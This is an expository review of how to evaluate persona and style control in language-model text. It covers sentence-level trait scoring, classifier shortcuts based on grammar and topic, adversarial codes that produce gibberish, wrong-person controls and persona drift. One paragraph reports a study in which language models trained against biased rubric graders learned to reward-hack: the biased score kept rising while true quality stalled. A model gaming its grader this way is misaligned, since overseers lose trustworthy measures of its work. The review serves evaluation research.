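A single score for a whole text can hide contradictions within it. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* with two short essays by GPT-4o, which they had told to be neither extroverted nor introverted. The first describes an uneventful day with coffee, work and a walk. The second switches between excitement about seeing friends and a sudden wish to be alone, but both essays average out to neutral.

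Shin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o score each sentence from 1 to 5 for the trait and discarded sentences that showed no sign of it. Their sentence accuracy is the share of the remaining sentences in the requested third of the scale. A second measure, internal consistency, shows how much the scores vary within a text:

consistency = 1 − 2 × standard deviation / (5 − 1)

A text made up entirely of 3s has a consistency of 1, and a text with equal numbers of 1s and 5s has a consistency of 0. The uneventful essay got the maximum score for both accuracy and consistency. The other essay scored 0 for accuracy and 0.06 for consistency.

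The second essay may not be out of character. Someone in the middle of the extraversion scale may enjoy a party and then want to go home, and need not be lukewarm about everything. The sentence scores count this mixture as a failure and are higher for bland writing.

To check GPT-4o as a judge, six people compared 250 pairs of sentences and chose the one in each pair that showed more of the trait. Their rankings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.67 to 0.76, depending on the trait. If there were no ties, they agreed with GPT-4o on about 84% to 88% of pairs. However, the test included only pairs that GPT-4o had scored differently. It also compared only how the sentences ranked, so it could not show whether GPT-4o's scores were too high overall.

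The team tested 12 models with high, neutral and low versions of each Big Five trait. The table shows GPT-4o's sentence accuracy, averaged over the five traits.

| Requested level | Interview | Essay | Social media post |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Neutral | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Low | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.43 |

The interview questions mention the trait directly, which probably makes it easier to express than in a free post. For neuroticism, "high" here means emotionally stable. Shin and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences pushes models toward socially desirable traits, making it hard for them to sound careless or close-minded.

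The neutral results may be partly due to the judge. GPT-4o both wrote and scored these texts, and it gave posts written for neutral personas an average of 4.17, well above the neutral range of 2.33 to 3.67. If GPT-4o tends to rate ordinary sentences as open or agreeable, as the Mainz chatbots did for openness, it scored some neutral posts too high.

Sentence accuracy and whole-text accuracy correlated at 0.91, so the two methods usually give high scores to the same models and personas. Sentence scores are most useful for locating a lapse in a long answer. They can miss a persona that depends on context, because a sarcastic "what a wonderful idea" looks sincere to a judge who reads it without the surrounding text.

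## When a classifier score misleads, and the controls that reveal it

A persona classifier can do well on its own test set and still give misleading scores for a generator's text. For example, a generator could reach the same 80% target accuracy by writing in a skeptical tone or just by writing about fraud.

### Text unlike the classifier's training examples

A classifier learns whatever separates the labels in its training texts, including coincidences. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, analyzed what this means for systems that filter their output. Such a system generates several texts and keeps one that a classifier considers free of toxic language. For a prompt h, it should draw from

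p(text | h, not toxic) ∝ p(text | h) × p*(not toxic | text)

where p* is the true relationship between text and toxicity. Nobody knows p*, so the system uses a classifier's estimate. Training makes that estimate accurate on average for the texts in the training collection. Filtering needs it to be accurate for texts drawn from p(text | h), which differs from prompt to prompt. The same argument applies to a persona classifier, and there the persona label itself also changes the distribution of texts.

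One example is an internet forum where toxic posts tend to contain grammatical errors. A classifier trained on the forum can treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. It will then accept toxic answers from a language model that writes grammatical sentences.

To test this, the team had GPT-3 insert grammatical mistakes into comments from a news platform, in the toxic comments for the training set and the harmless ones for the test set. A BERT classifier classified only 6% of the test comments correctly, so reversing its answers would have made it 94% accurate. The researchers had deliberately made the test extreme by also flipping a quarter of the true labels, which made grammar a more useful cue.

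A second test trained the classifier on ordinary comments and evaluated it on text generated by GPT-3, with labels from human annotators. The classifier's F1 score was 0.54 on continuations of sentences from the web and 0.16 on statements that GPT-3 attributed to people in heated conversations. F1 also falls when toxic texts are rarer, so a difference in how common they were may explain some of the gap. But on the heated conversations, the average negative log-probability of the correct label was 0.99, which is worse than the 0.69 a classifier would get by answering "50%" every time.

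Zheng, Shi and colleagues tried to solve the problem with invariant learning, which divides the training texts into groups, such as comments from different sites, and penalizes a classifier that does much better on some groups than on others. This makes a cue that works in only one group less useful. In the grammar test, the method raised accuracy from 6% to 16%, still far below guessing. On GPT-3's text, it did not help significantly when the researchers tuned it on the training data alone. When they tuned it on labelled samples of GPT-3's text, the best version lowered the loss on heated conversations from 1.02 to 0.69, the same as always predicting 50%. Human labels on a sample of the generator's texts are therefore still the safer remedy, and the sample should cover each kind of prompt.

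*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) later found a similar shift in classifiers that predict author traits, by comparing their predictions for people's texts before and after a language model rewrote them. The classifiers assigned the rewritten texts to older age groups more often, with an effect size of 1.09 standard deviations, although the same people had written the originals. They also predicted stronger moral concerns (0.61). A generator prompted with an elderly persona could therefore score well because the classifier associates machine-polished prose with age. Testing text from the same generator without a persona label would reveal this, since that text would score well too.

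### Topic in place of persona

If the skeptics in a training collection write about politics and the enthusiasts write about travel, a classifier can tell them apart without learning anything about tone. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, measured how much this can inflate accuracy. They used English translations of the Bible, in which the same passage exists in several styles, and varied how many passages the styles shared. Their measure of overlap is

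α = 1 − I(C; S) / H(S)

Here H(S) is the uncertainty about a text's style, and I(C; S) is the part that knowing the passage removes. With two translations, H(S) is 1 bit. If 40% of each translation's passages also appear in the other, the passage identifies the style in the remaining 60% of cases. I(C; S) is then 0.6 bits and α is 0.4.

A classifier trained on two translations with no shared passages was 94.9% accurate on test data that also had no shared passages. When both translations in the test data covered the same passages, its accuracy fell to 55.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A classifier trained with full overlap scored 87.4% and 86.7% on the same two tests. It had learned more about style than the first classifier, despite scoring lower on the test with no shared passages. Training with a little overlap (α = 0.2) gave only 65.4% on the fully shared test.

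The remedy is to train on the same content in every persona, much as Maiya and colleagues gave all their characters the same questions.

Topic can also inflate a classifier's score for generated text. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, gave a language model an outline of a scientific paper and three other abstracts by the same author, then had it write the paper's abstract in that author's style. A classifier then matched each result to one of about 200 authors. Random guessing would be right 0.5% of the time.

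| Paper described | Source of the abstract | Assigned to the target author |
|---|---|---|
| Target author's | Written by the author | 53.2% |
| Target author's | Generated in the author's style | 49.8% |
| Target author's | Generated with no information about the author | 31.0% |
| Someone else's | Generated in the target author's style | 0.3% |

The style information added 18.8 points, raising the score from 31.0% to 49.8%. Measuring the gain from guessing instead would give 49 points, but much of that comes from topic, because researchers tend to write about the same subjects from paper to paper. The result in the last row may mean that the classifier fails to recognize an author's style on an unfamiliar topic, or that the generator fails to carry the style over to one. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

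Another check is to withhold the text and supply only its topic. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) gave the language model Claude Opus 5.5 the topics of 34 recent papers and asked for two people who work on them. The model named at least one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases when given five keywords, in 53% when given the title and abstract, and more often when given the full text. The abstract also contains the authors' own wording, so the 53% doesn't come from topic alone. For a persona classifier, the equivalent would be to replace each generated text with a neutral list of its subjects. If the classifier still recovers the requested persona, at least part of its score comes from the texts' subject matter.

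Putting different topics in the training and test sets helps only if the topics differ in content. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* (2024) warns that topics with different names can share much of their content, which can inflate scores and change which model ranks first.

### Grading with the classifier used in training

A generator trained or steered to raise a classifier's score can exploit the classifier's mistakes, which was already a risk in the 2019 story experiment. *The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) gives an extreme example. Its generator writes restaurant reviews from a list of numbers called a concept code. Small classifiers inside the system predict the review's sentiment, the writer's gender, the cuisine and the tense from this code. To request a combination of these attributes, a user can search for a code that the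 classifiers assign to that combination.

The search succeeded by the internal classifiers' standard. But when separate classifiers judged the generated reviews, average accuracy ranged from 41.5% to 46.9% across four language models. Random guessing would give 42.5%, because three of the attributes have two possible values and cuisine has five. The codes found by the search were three to seven times as far from the training codes as working codes are, and the generator turned them into repetitive or irrelevant text. Bing and Shao also trained a small network to predict the average code of real reviews with the requested attributes. On the same combinations, this raised accuracy from 43% to 68% in the smallest model and from 41% to 82% in a billion-parameter model.

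The damage can also appear gradually. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models using graders with known biases, such as a preference for self-praise. After a certain point in training, the biased score kept rising while an unbiased score levelled off or fell. Some of the affected models hardly declined on a general test of chat ability, so such a test would not have revealed the problem.

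*Mix and Match* (2022) reports scores from a separate classifier as well as from the one that guided the generator. The separate classifier also needs different training data, or it may share the guiding classifier's mistakes.

Even a separate classifier's score can vary when researchers retrain the same system. *Style Transfer for Texts* (2019) found enough variation for the error margins of some competing systems to overlap, and attributed some of this variation to adversarial training, in which a generator and a classifier are trained against each other. A difference between two persona methods therefore means little until researchers have trained each one several times.

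A separate classifier may also detect differences that readers hardly notice. *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs* (2026) changed a model's personality by altering its internal activity, then measured how often a language model judge and human evaluators correctly identified the change. For conscientiousness, the judge was right 94% of the time and people 98%. For agreeableness the figures were 78% and 58%, and for openness 50% and 30%. If the persona is meant for human readers, the human figures matter more.

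### Broken text with a high score

Most persona classifiers have to choose a label even when the text is nonsense, so nonsense can score well. In one test, Bing and Shao requested a single combination of attributes, a negative review of an American restaurant written in the present tense by a man. Codes found by the search made the billion-parameter model produce a jumble of words with an average perplexity of 1,181, about 27 times that of reviews generated from a real review's code. The classifiers still gave the jumble an average accuracy of 64.2%.

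On garbled text, the classifiers tended to output "negative", "male" and "present tense", which happened to match three of the four requested attributes. When the researchers requested 39 other combinations, accuracy fell to 41.3%. The problem was also visible in the scores for individual attributes, since accuracy was 100% for gender in every run but below chance for cuisine. Requesting every persona equally often and reporting the results for each one separately would expose this kind of error.

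It would not expose text that is damaged but still recognizable, such as SEPD's ungrammatical stories or the answers of a strongly steered model. Detecting that damage requires a separate measure of quality. Perplexity detects a jumble of words, but Popp and colleagues reject it because repetitive text is easy to predict and can get a good score. Instead, they had a language model compare each generated abstract with the author's real one, in both orders to cancel out any preference for the text that comes first. This judge tends to favor machine-written text, so only the differences between systems are informative.

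A text can also be fluent but ignore the request. Popp and colleagues therefore had the same judge decide whether an abstract and a paper's introduction belonged together. The judge made 18 errors in 2,464 test pairs, although half combined unrelated papers and were probably easy. Izawa and colleagues report perplexity as well as trait and coherence scores, and calculate it with the unsteered model. The steered model could assign low perplexity to its own odd sentences.

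### Another person's history

In Cho and Cheong's wrong-person control, using a random person's vector lowered the score to about chance. Romanova and colleagues show why such a drop is easy to misread. Their main task was categorizing news with six of the user's earlier articles, so their effect sizes can't be applied to persona writing, but their testing method can.

| History supplied | Accuracy | Points below the user's own history |
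|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other people's articles, matched on category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 |
| None, in a model trained without histories | 77.1% | 2.3 |
| A similar user's | 75.8% | 3.6 |
| None, in a model trained with histories | 74.5% | 4.8 |
| A random user's | 69.2% | 10.1 |

Replacing the history with a random one lowered the score by 10.1 points, but this drop overstates the benefit of personalization. A model that had never learned to use histories scored only 2.3 points below the personalized one, so most of the drop came from the harm done by a misleading history. Removing the history from the personalized model also exaggerates the benefit, because that model was trained with histories.

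A random user also tends to read about different subjects. Romanova and colleagues replaced the six articles with only their category labels, such as "sports" or "politics". The gap between a user's own labels and a random user's was 8.7 points, or 86% of the gap with full articles. Supplying a history instead of hiding it raised accuracy by 9.7 points when the history included the new article's category, and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points when it did not.

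The researchers then trained models on half of the users and tested them on both halves. For users seen in training, their own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points. For unseen users the advantage was 0.65 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 2.2, so there may be no advantage. The random swap still lowered scores for unseen users by 7.9 points. Anyone who ran only that control would have concluded that the method worked well for unseen users.

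For familiar users, the model may use the history only to identify the user. When Romanova and colleagues trained a model with each user's history replaced by that of one fixed similar user, accuracy was 78.9%, almost as high as with the real histories. Restoring the users' own histories lowered it to 76.1%. The experiment can't show whether the model learned which answers go with which history or learned from the substitute's reading habits.

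Cho and Cheong tested people who were absent from training, so memorized identities can't explain their result. But their random swap changes topic as well as personality. A stricter control would swap the vectors of two people who write about the same topics but have different personality types. If the classifier's estimate changes with the vector, topic can't explain the change. Swapping the vectors of two people who have the same type but write about different topics would show how much topic contributes.

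### Personas that fade or change with the task

Most persona tests score a single answer or a short conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models in conversations of more than 100 rounds. The models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. In each conversation, the user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a shortbread recipe. To save computation, the team generated each conversation once, cut it off at ten points, and asked the same test questions after each shortened version.

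In the conversations about ordinary tasks, a judge model's ratings of the characters' knowledge, style and consistency had fallen significantly by round 7 and did not recover. In the interviews, the ratings fell significantly only in the last rounds. The team also counted the word patterns that distinguished a character's answers from those of the same model without a persona. By the end of the conversations, that count had fallen by 41.27% (95% interval 36.50% to 45.73%).

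The models drifted back to their usual assistant style rather than becoming erratic. Larger models stayed in character better but still declined significantly. The conversations fit within every model's context window, so the persona description was still in context. The researchers suggest that the accumulating text dilutes the description's effect, as a long conversation can also dilute the effect of a soft prefix.

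The judge's ratings are imprecise. They exactly matched a human rater's for only 64% of the sampled utterances, though they were within one point on the five-point scale for 94%. A loss of distinctive word patterns can be measured without the judge. Many real conversations reach seven rounds, though very few reach 100.

A persona can also come through in one format and not in another. Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, gave five models personas defined by happiness, occupation, personality or political views. The models filled in surveys, wrote essays and social media posts, and answered questions in single-turn and longer chats. The researchers measured consistency by entropy:

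entropy = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log(number of labels)

P(x) is the share of responses that received label x. Entropy is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels are evenly split. Nine "happy" responses and one "sad" one give an entropy of 0.47.

In surveys, essays and social media posts, the models were significantly more consistent on the traits in their persona than on unassigned traits. In chats the difference was not significant (p = 0.10 for single questions and 0.09 for longer exchanges), which may reflect the small sample of five models. On assigned traits, social media posts had an average consistency rank of 4.10 and single-question chats 1.55, where 1 is the least consistent and 5 the most. A persona that is detectable in a survey may be hard to detect in chat, which is the main use of these models.

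A model's text can receive consistent classifier labels without expressing the requested persona. The happiness labels for Qwen-2.5 32B had an entropy of 0.18 when its persona specified a mood and 0.14 when it specified only Big Five traits. The model sounds cheerful by default, so its happiness labels agree even when the persona doesn't specify a mood. Persona labels also affected traits they did not mention. Sad personas came across as more introverted and less conscientious than happy ones, so a classifier could label text as introverted when the generator had only been told to be sad.

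### The checks a convincing result would report

To show that a generator can write in five personas, a developer would run the same prompts under each persona label and once with no label, using prompts that fix the topic. The main result would be the full table that the 2019 story experiment lacked, with a row for each of the six conditions and a column for each persona showing how often the classifier assigned it. The table would show whether the classifier assigns one persona by default, whether the generator sounds cheerful even without a label, and whether the label for one persona also raises the score for another.

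The classifier should not have been used to train the generator or select its output, and its own training texts should cover the same content in every persona. People should label a random sample from each row without knowing which persona the developer requested. Each score should appear beside a coherence rating and the range of scores across several training runs.

For vectors that represent individual people, the test should use people absent from training. The developer would swap each person's vector for a random person's and for a similar person's, and would also test a generator trained without vectors. They would then repeat the main test in a second format and after ten or more rounds of ordinary requests.

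If the classifier calls 70% of the texts labelled "skeptical" skeptical, and 55% of the unlabelled texts, the label adds 15 percentage points. If those figures are 58% and 55% after ten rounds, the label adds only 3 points, so most of its effect has gone.
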